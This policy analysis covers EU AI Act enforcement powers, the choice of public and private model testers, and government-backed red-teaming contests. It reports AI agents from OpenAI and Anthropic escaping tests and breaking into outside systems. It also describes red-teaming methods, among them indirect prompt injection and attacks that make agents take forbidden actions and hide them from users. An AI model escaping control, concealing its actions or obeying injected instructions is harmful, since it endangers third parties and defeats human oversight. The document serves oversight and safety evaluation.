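The regulation sets no maximum duration for an interim order and no minimum notice before one takes effect. A provider could therefore lose access to the EU market almost as abruptly as Anthropic lost Fable 5 in June. Unlike in that case, the Commission would have to issue a formal decision under a rule written for this purpose, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The company might argue that such a broad power belongs in the Act itself, because an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in procedural details. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. No court has yet ruled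 on this question.

### A hypothetical case

To see how a case might run, suppose an invented company, Halden, has a systemic-risk model on the EU market, and members of the scientific panel come to believe the model could help attackers break into hospital networks.

1. The panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90. Halden has no right to reply yet. It won't get the panel's internal papers later either, because the right to see the Commission's file doesn't cover them.

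2. The Commission uses Article 91 to ask for Halden's test reports and incident records. Halden is entitled to know the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline, and it can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission could skip this step in a systemic-risk case, but the reports will help its testers decide where to look.

3. It turns out that Halden tested the model only on small, simple networks. The AI Office consults the Board, talks to Halden about its safeguards and opens an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission then issues a decision that demands the version Halden's own engineers use, within three weeks, and appoints two outside experts. Halden can object in writing that an expert isn't independent. It can also argue that the demand goes beyond what the evaluation needs, but nothing in the regulation stops the clock while it argues.

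4. The testers find that the model can carry out most of such an attack. This gives the Commission grounds to request risk-reducing measures under Article 93. In a structured dialogue Halden offers to add a stricter filter and have the model tested again, and the Commission makes that commitment binding.

5. The Commission also suspects that Halden neglected its duty to assess this risk, so it opens proceedings towards a fine and sends its preliminary findings. Halden now has at least 21 days to answer in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents that the findings mention, minus other parties' business secrets. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the rest of the file without redactions, as long as they don't pass it on to Halden.

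6. The Commission either fines Halden under Article 101 or closes the case. It has five years from the day of the infringement. Requests for information or access restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Halden can take a fine to the Court of Justice, and the time limit stops running while the case is pending.

If the alert had described attacks already under way, the Commission could have issued an interim order at any point before step 5, provided it had prima facie evidence of an infringement. Halden would have gained its strongest rights only afterwards, because a provider can't see the file until it has received the preliminary findings. The procedure protects a company well against an unjustified fine, but less well against an early demand for access or a temporary ban. The regulation also sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation, so Halden might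 have replaced the model before the decision arrived.

### The powers in use

The Commission was already in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers took effect. That summer both companies disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three organisations. On 31 July officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether a formal step would follow.

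The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The first letters probably went out on the earlier date, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and dealt with the AI Office directly, and 24 August was a Monday while 29 August was a Saturday. The later date could be that of another batch or of the first public reports.

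Sources also differ on the number of recipients. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received questions on copyright and training data alone, in addition to those asked about safety. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports smaller figures from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on security and about 20 received questions on copyright. Her figures add up to roughly 30, so Mondaq's number is most likely the total for both groups. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

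The safety questions covered security, the use of independent evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work because, Virkkunen said, the models are now so advanced that testing them takes great expertise and enough time. The Commission was therefore using the requests both to collect evidence and to tell companies what standard of testing to expect.

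Lawyers writing on Mondaq warn that model providers can be fined for ignoring a request, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information". They say that companies can decline simple requests about AI systems, the products built on models, where the AI Office supervises those systems.

The later questions about the escapes are harder to date. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and then sent them formal requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October. But according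 to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent specific questions on the incidents "last Friday", 6 November.

These accounts are mostly consistent if there were two rounds of requests. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects as in August. Five days earlier, she had said that the security part covered whether models run in environments they can't escape. The October stories therefore probably describe the August requests, which already touched on containment, and the detailed questions about particular incidents followed on 6 November. This doesn't explain Bloomberg's October date, but the commissioner's on-the-record statement is better evidence than an anonymous one. There may also have been informal contact in between.

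The November questions covered how many incidents had happened, which of them affected Europe and which models were involved. According to Uuk, a Commission spokesperson said they also covered how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. That is a serious problem for a system built on self-reporting, because even a severe fine can't make a company report an escape it hasn't noticed.

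Bloomberg reported that by December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no infringement, and there is no public sign that it has opened an Article 92 evaluation of any model. Formal proceedings would not be such an evaluation, because their purpose is to prepare a possible fine and the Commission can open them without testing anything.

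The EU eventually tested Anthropic's Mythos. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the AI Office's powers began, so the arrangement was probably voluntary. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* says the test took months to arrange after the US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that it could happen again. A legal right to access doesn't solve this problem, because if the US forbids an American company to share a model with foreigners and the EU demands access, the company has to break one side's rules. It may well decide that the American penalty is worse.

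The Commission also has political reasons to move slowly. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and fines or access orders against OpenAI and Anthropic would add to that dispute. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has far too few staff for the risks, and he also wants the Commission to guarantee the office political backing and independence. The November open letter calls on the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

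### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The Commission's planned proceedings depend on a disputed point of law. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Several lawyers have concluded that the Act doesn't apply to the summer's escapes, which happened during tests.

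Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament share this reading and are alarmed by it. They say the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected". They want to close what they see as a gap, but their argument would also help the companies if the case went to court.

The Commission rejects it. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reproduces an official's more cautious remarks to Euronews. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.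 Under both statements, the Act begins to apply when a model escapes and causes effects in the EU.

This rule has a sensible purpose. The exemption lets companies experiment without regulatory burdens while their experiments stay in the laboratory, and an agent attacking another company's servers is no longer in the laboratory. But the wording is a problem for the Commission, because a company that loses control of a model hasn't put it on the market in any ordinary sense. The exception for real-world testing doesn't fit well either, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to test on live systems.

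Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The same exemption applies here, unless the provider already had duties for the model. If one of the escaped models was on sale in the EU at the time, its provider would find it much harder to claim that the Act did not yet apply. That may be partly why the AI Office asked the companies which models were involved.

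The answer also affects how early the EU can test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that providers must have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, so they have to do much of their Article 55 work before launch. But if the Commission doesn't apply the rules to a model that stays safely inside its test environment, it apparently can't use Article 92 to examine that model before release. The AI Office would then need the developer's consent, as UK AISI and the US centre do.

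## Choosing the testers: public staff, contractors and private auditors

A government with access to a model still has to decide who will test it. This section compares public staff, contractors and private auditors. Open challenges usually supplement these three options.

| | Public staff | Contractors paid by government | Auditors paid by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Depends on whether the government can recruit people whom AI companies also want | A specialist for each risk | Often experienced with frontier models, but quality varies |
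| Independence | No commercial interest in the result, but exposed to political pressure | Depends on the contractor's other clients | Weakest, because the company under test is the client |
| Security clearance | Easiest to arrange | Possible, but the government has to vet outsiders | Unlikely unless a government sponsors it |
| Cost to the public | Highest | Limited to the contract | Almost nothing |
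| Control of the findings | Government | Government, if the contract says so | Mostly the developer |

### Public staff and their budgets

Congress gave the US centre, CAISI, $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts that annual $10 million at about one-eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times as much as CAISI. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan covers two years, so Transformer counts about $15 million for this year.

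The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, or almost six times $15 million. The Associated Press' ratio fits another official figure, the £240 million that the UK government allocated to the institute in its latest spending review. If that money covers the four years from 2026/27, as the parent department's research budget does, it comes to £60 million a year, which is about $80 million, or eight times the American appropriation.

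The funding gap between the British institute and CAISI will probably widen. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify a period, but even if spread over four years, the money would add about $40 million a year, four times CAISI's whole appropriation.

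A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would write the American centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. According to Transformer's sources, a House rule also currently caps such bills at $20 million. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding, perhaps because it values the testing or because it prefers a voluntary tester to a regulator.

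Agence Europe counted about 140 staff at the AI Office in Brussels, but many of them work on matters other than frontier model safety, such as support for research and innovation. The Office also has to do legal work that the British and American testers don't, including drafting information requests and preparing cases for fines. This is one reason it buys in much of its testing expertise.

### Who works for the public testers

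People who can test a frontier model can usually earn far more by building one. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, told a House hearing that CAISI should recruit people for "tours of duty", periods of government service between private jobs. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest-researcher arrangements as an alternative to federal employment. Short stays make it easier to attract experts, but the centre has to keep replacing them, and a tester who expects to return to industry may hesitate to offend a future employer.

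UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer estimates that it has over three times as many staff in total as the American centre. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The American centre has Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. People with this experience know how developers train and test their models, so they can tell when a company's account leaves something out. They may also share the industry's assumptions about which risks matter.

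The larger institute's advantage in testing is difficult to measure. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This fits the difference in resources but is weak evidence about skill, because developers decide what goes into these documents and some American findings may be classified.

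Public testers are also subject to political control. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of CAISI. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. A centre that loses its leaders this way will find it harder to recruit from the companies whose staff it needs most.

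Britain has a different problem because its government now accepts large benefits in kind from two companies whose models UK AISI tests. OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new AI Biosecurity Lab, part of the Treasury's October package, with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. UK AISI itself doesn't receive this support.

The clearest advantage of public staff is that a government can give them security clearance and show them intelligence about real attackers. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. CAISI can draw on cleared specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce. The European Commission has no intelligence agency of its own, and its AI Office depends more on member states and outsiders for such knowledge.

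A government that employs the testers also controls the findings, but it may not use them. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, according to Transformer, but the test results seem to have had little influence on a decision that White House aides and cabinet members fought over.

### The European tender

The AI Office chose to buy much of its expertise through a single tender. The European Commission's 2025 notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Their total value is €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

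1. **CBRN risks.** This lot covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the winning consortium. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks, as its partners. Three subcontractors add threat modelling (GovAI), knowledge of the weapons themselves (Nemesys Insights) and the engineering of tests (Equistamp).

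2. **Cyber offence.** The contractor looks at how far models can help with attacks on computer systems.

3. **Loss of control.** This concerns models that act in ways people can't reliably stop or correct.

4. **Harmful manipulation.** The concern here is that a model could influence people's beliefs or behaviour against their interests. FAR.AI does red-teaming for this lot too, as a subcontractor.

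5. **Sociotechnical risks.** These arise from the way people and institutions use a model, such as discrimination in decisions that rely on it. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won this work. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

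6. **An interface for testing agents.** The contractor supplies software, cloud support and methods for running many kinds of benchmark, especially complex ones in which a model acts by itself. The other five lots can all use this.

The first five contractors have similar tasks, though the amount of each varies by lot. They start with workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and what test result should cause concern. They then build new tests, which stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure for assessing a risk and reporting the result, and regularly brief the Office on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

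Red-teaming and human uplift studies come under "ad hoc and on demand services". The contractors will therefore spend much of their time preparing tests, and the Office can call them in when it needs a particular model attacked. This suits a regulator that may evaluate few models, because it doesn't have to employ a full red team between cases. But it is risky in an emergency if the specialists are busy with other clients.

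FAR.AI's contract lasts three years and Technopolis' runs to the end of 2028. If all six contracts last about as long, the Commission will spend about €3 million a year. An even split would give each lot roughly €500,000 a year, which the CBRN lot has to share among several organisations. This would pay for a small team to develop and maintain tests, but large uplift studies could use up a lot of it because they need many participants and expert supervision.

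The tender still gives the Office a range of skills that it would struggle to hire one by one. Few people understand both virology and the testing of language models, and those who do may not want a permanent job in Brussels. The Office also keeps the private tests, so it can go on using them after a contract ends. However, it needs enough expert staff of its own to judge whether a contractor's test is sound.

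Technopolis helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose models and will now help build the tools to enforce the AI Act. The firm knows the rules well, but if its tests exposed a weakness in the Code, it would be criticising a document it had worked on.

### SecureBio and Scale AI

The EU contract is SecureBio's second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI in the United States, according to SecureBio (2026). For the Commission, it will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats they miss. It will also run studies comparing models with human experts. Without such a comparison, a score of 40% could mean that a model is useless or that it beats most virologists.

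Two governments that hire the same specialist can avoid paying twice to develop a test, and can compare their results more easily. But a flaw in the specialist's test may mislead them both. If SecureBio's test left out an important step in making a biological weapon, US and EU officials could both conclude that a dangerous model was safe, and each might take the other's result as confirmation.

Scale AI and the US centre announced their joint research agreement in February 2025. FedScoop reported on their first benchmark, DualChem, only after the centre's renaming in autumn 2026. NIST often uses this type of agreement to work with outsiders, and has signed another through CAISI with OpenMined, an American non-profit.

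Earlier chemistry benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, which models can learn to recognise from the wording. The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions that an honest chemist might also ask, about designing molecules, making them and managing chemical information. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half of the dual-use questions right, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered a question even when they had identified a possible harmful use for it.

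Answering is not necessarily a failure, because most people who ask about a chemical process have a legitimate reason. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern, which is more worrying. A developer could respond by training its model to weigh risk against benefit better, instead of making it refuse more chemistry questions overall.

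The scores are weaker evidence of how much a model would help an actual attacker. Someone who gets a correct answer about a synthesis still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may not notice when the next answer is wrong. An uplift study would come closer to measuring that help, but it costs more and is hard to run safely.

Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, while officials should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of work is sensible if the government employs people who can question Scale's analysis. Scale released DualChem's headline results when CAISI had stopped publishing its own reports, so the public learned more from Scale than from the agency.

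### How the EU checks independence

The European Commission has detailed rules for experts whom it appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Article 3 of its 2026 implementing regulation lists what it must consider when it decides whether an expert is independent of AI providers:

- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with others;
- whether the Commission has appointed the expert to conduct evaluations before;
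- whether the expert has had contracts with the provider under investigation, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

The expert must also declare any interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The provider can send the Commission reasoned objections. The Commission may end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

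Under Article 4, the Commission can find experts by publishing a call, keeping a standing list of people who answered one, or using public procurement. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel, whose independence it has already checked. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for a provider during their term or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their declarations, which extend to relevant circumstances of close family members, go on a public website. Articles 3 and 4 of the later regulation don't require the declarations of other experts to be published.

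Appointing testers from the panel is quick, but it could create a different conflict of interest. A member who helped draft an alert about a model might later be appointed to test it, and would then be checking their own warning. The Commission must consider whether the appointment would affect the member's work on the panel and, if so, give that work to someone else.

The secrecy rules are less demanding than a security clearance. The Commission must assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and panel members must follow the EU's rules on classified information. But Article 3 doesn't require the Commission to vet outside experts for access to national secrets, so a member state might not want to share intelligence with them.

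Scale AI is a useful test case for the independence rules because it serves both governments and private companies. Suppose in March 2027 the Commission wants to know whether an OpenAI model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and considers appointing Scale because of DualChem.

The Commission would first look at who owns Scale. Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025 and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. The stake matters even though the model comes from OpenAI, because the regulation concerns independence from any provider. It could even give Scale a reason to judge the model too harshly, since OpenAI competes with Meta.

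Any contract between Scale and a model provider that was in force at any time since March 2026 would count, whether the client was OpenAI or a competitor. If Scale's last such job had ended in January 2026, that job would fall outside the minimum period, but the words "at least" allow the Commission to look further back. Scale would have to declare these interests, and OpenAI could object to the appointment.

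These ties would not automatically disqualify Scale, because the regulation requires the Commission to take them into account but doesn't say how much weight to give them. But another provider's 49% stake would be very hard to overlook, so the Commission would probably choose someone else, or buy a set of questions from Scale and have independent experts run the test.

Buying only the questions from Scale would still leave a conflict of interest, because Scale also supplies training data to AI developers. It could hold a secret test while selling material to the firms that have to pass it. If its staff reused similar examples in their work for a client, even unintentionally, that client's model would do better on the test without becoming any safer. A government can guard against this by adding questions that the contractor never sees and checking whether the scores on the two sets differ.

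Read strictly, the 12-month rule would also exclude many of the people with the most recent experience, because developers are among the main customers for frontier-model testing. The Commission can use its discretion to accept an expert with a small or distant tie, but doing so gives the provider an argument for contesting the result. Article 3 also applies only to experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. A tender contractor that designs tests or briefs officials doesn't appear to face the same check unless the Commission appoints it to evaluate a model.

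### Auditors that the developer pays

When the developer hires the tester, the government has to rely on rules about when the developer must hire one and whom it can choose. In the EU, these rules are mostly in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that has signed the chapter must test a model with systemic risk itself and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. The outsiders need knowledge of the risk in question, experience of testing models and proper information security.

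The Code allows two exceptions. A company can do without outside evaluators for a particular risk if it shows that the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model. It can also do without them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

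The first exception means companies don't have to pay for the same test after every small update, but it lets them make the initial judgement that little has changed. The second exists because there may not be enough good evaluators. A company could also qualify for it by offering too little money or access to attract one, so the AI Office would need to check what the company offered as well as how long it searched.

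The Code does not bind companies that haven't signed it, and Meta refused to sign when it came out. Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, but it requires adversarial testing without saying that an outsider must do it. Commissioner Virkkunen's statement that companies have to use outside experts is therefore stronger than the article's wording. A company that hasn't signed can try to show that it meets its duties by other means. If it relies only on its own staff, it will have to convince the AI Office that their testing is good enough.

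The White House Accord of September 2026 is not legally binding, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Its external auditors check whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. Their job is narrower than that of the Code's evaluators because they don't have to examine what the model itself can do.

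The Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They can therefore choose their auditors and help decide what a good audit looks like. The directors who receive the audit reports have good reasons to heed a serious finding, including their legal duties and the company's reputation, but the government may never see it. The Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises.

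State law can add binding duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much they used third-party evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Customers and journalists can use these disclosures to see which companies rely only on their own testing. They learn little about the quality of outside testing, since a week of restricted access and a thorough examination can both count.

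A federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would go further by having CAISI license and oversee independent organisations that audit models, according to Transformer. Frontier developers would have to engage one of these auditors but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Obernolte and his co-author, Lori Trahan, hadn't formally introduced the bill when Transformer wrote about it and have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

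Licensing would change the auditor's incentives even if the developer still paid for the audit. An auditor that approved a dangerous model to please a client could lose its licence, and with it all its other clients. But the centre would have to inspect the auditors' work and sometimes repeat their tests, or it would have little basis for taking a licence away. That would require many more skilled staff than $10 million a year can pay for.

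## Running open challenges, prizes and bounties

Most open challenges reward people for attacking a model, but a few reward them for building a new test, which requires different skills and a different kind of prize. American and British public bodies have backed several challenges since 2023, while the EU has no publicly known equivalent.

### Who may enter

The first large public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised it with White House backing. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the president's science office, states that no public event had assessed language models this way before. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange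 More Than 165,000 Messages*.

The Defcon contest was open to hackers and the general public, and 2,244 people took part. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, and the winners got a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Participants produced over 17,000 conversations on topics from hacking to misinformation, or fewer than eight each on average, so the organisers collected a wide range of first attempts but little sustained work.

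The organisers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, according to *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023). A public report followed in 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the report's statement that its authors worked independently, although some came from Cohere and Google, whose models were in the contest. The companies also saw the report before publication.

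The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office limited one exercise to people who knew the subject. Humane Intelligence ran it for the office, covering two possible uses of language models in military medicine: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three popular models, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. A clinician might notice that a fluent summary leaves out an allergy, an omission a hacker could easily miss.

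The participants reported more than 800 findings. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) quotes the Pentagon as calling them "potential vulnerabilities and biases", so the total doesn't show how many would have harmed a patient. The follow-up may matter more than the total, because the department expected to turn the results into datasets for judging future vendors and tools, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). An earlier exercise in the same programme, in spring 2024, paid a bounty.

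### Which models and harms are in scope

NIST opened the pilot of its ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme to any adult living in the United States. The programme invited developers to submit models for three layers of testing: general model tests, red-teaming and large-scale field tests. Mintz's *NIST Invites AI Developers to Submit Models for Risk Assessment Testing* (2024) dates the launch to May 2024. Humane Intelligence ran the public red-teaming online that September and October, with 457 people enrolled.

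Participants attacked three language models in three everyday settings. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film guide to reveal spoilers (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). These are mild harms for a government exercise, but anyone could safely work on them, and the programme aimed to improve methods of measurement. However, a film guide's refusal to reveal spoilers gives officials little evidence about whether a model would withhold help with a weapon.

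The British exercise dealt with AI agents, which can do damage through their actions as well as their writing. The AI security company Gray Swan ran the competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with UK AISI as the main sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and UK AISI staff, describes 44 scenarios with simulated tools, in which entrants tried to make agents leak confidential information, adopt unauthorised goals, produce prohibited content or take forbidden actions. In one scenario, a sales agent had to obey a legal limit of $35 per vial of insulin, and entrants had to get it to charge at least $350.

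Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly in every type of scenario. Gray Swan (2025) put the success rate per attempt at 1.47% for the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 6.49% for the least robust, Llama 3.3 70B.

Entrants did much better with indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads during its work, such as a web page or a log file. These attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Both rates must have a different base from the rates per model, because only about 3.4 of every 100 attempts in the competition succeeded. The gap still suggests that the material an agent reads deserves at least as much attention as its users.

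### What counts as a finding, and who judges it

If organisers accept any reply a model shouldn't have given, they can end up with thousands of trivial findings. AI Village changed its rules for this reason when it returned to DEF CON in 2024. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* explains that the new contest was meant to uncover major flaws in a model rather than one-off jailbreaks, which are often easy to find.

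The UK competition set written criteria for each scenario. The model had to produce most of the harmful content, so entrants couldn't just have it repeat what they supplied. A panel of AI judges gave an immediate verdict, which entrants could appeal to human experts. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, experts from the British and American institutes calibrated the AI judges and were available for appeals. Having judges from outside the industry helped because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had put money into a contest that ranked their own models.

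Automated judging was unavoidable at this scale, but it probably accepted some weak findings. The organisers later used a stricter AI judge to filter the successful attacks before choosing 4,700 for a reusable benchmark.

UK AISI and several developers sponsored Gray Swan's next big competition on agents, in late 2025, and CAISI helped design the analysis. This competition defined success more narrowly. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that in most scenarios an agent had to carry out a harmful action and conceal it in its final reply to the user. Software checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply. Concealed failures are more worrying than obvious ones because the user has no reason to step in.

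The competition had 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to find this out first, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. Most models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made some easier to fool.

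### How a prize rule shapes the results

Suppose two contestants, Ana and Ben, enter a competition to attack AI agents. Ana finds one weakness and, by slightly adapting her attack, exploits it in 60 combinations of model and scenario. Ben finds five unrelated weaknesses, each of which he can exploit in only one combination. Nobody else has found any of the six.

| Prize rule | Ana: 1 weakness, 60 successes | Ben: 5 weaknesses, 5 successes |
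|---|---|---|
| $5 for each success | $300 | $25 |
| $300 for the first example of each new weakness | $300 | $1,500 |

Under the first rule, Ben would do better next time by finding one attack that works and reusing it, as Ana did. The organiser would then get a long list of successful attacks that a developer might be able to stop with a single fix. The second rule gives participants a reason to look for new attacks.

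But under the second rule, Ana has no reason to continue after her first success, so the organiser doesn't learn that her weakness affects 60 combinations. Affecting so many may make it more urgent than all five of Ben's. In the late 2025 competition, one person contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A prize for novelty alone might have brought in only the first. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a new weakness, which is much harder than counting successes and gives contestants more to argue about.

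The UK competition mostly rewarded contestants for the number of successes they achieved. About three-quarters of its $171,800 went to prizes ranked by number of successes and to pools divided among all successes. Gray Swan's rules give the example of a $15,000 pool with 3,000 successes, each worth $5. Contestants had to earn at least $100 across all prizes to be paid, so under these rules Ben's $25 would have carried over to a future competition.

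The organisers limited repetition by letting each person score only once for a given model and scenario, so rewording a successful attack on the same target earned nothing more. Contestants could still reuse the attack on other models or scenarios. The first person to defeat a model in every scenario released in a given week also received a $300 bonus. The bonus rewarded speed and coverage, but a contestant could win it with one adaptable attack.

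A $10,000 side contest for cases in which a model refused a harmless request rewarded variety most clearly, because each person's entries had to differ meaningfully from one another. The side contest also gave some protection against an obvious misuse of the main results, since a developer could make its model harder to attack by having it refuse almost everything.

The top five contestants all finished with 924 successes. There were 44 scenarios, and 924 is 21 times 44, so they had probably beaten nearly everything there was to beat, and speed decided their order. A prize for finding new kinds of weakness would have given them a reason to keep looking.

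Judges can also choose to pay for only a small share of submissions. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a private project that asked for clear, reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The project received 295 submissions and paid for nine. Such a contest gives officials a few cases to study closely, but it provides almost no evidence of how often models fail, and most entrants are not paid.

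### Who receives the data

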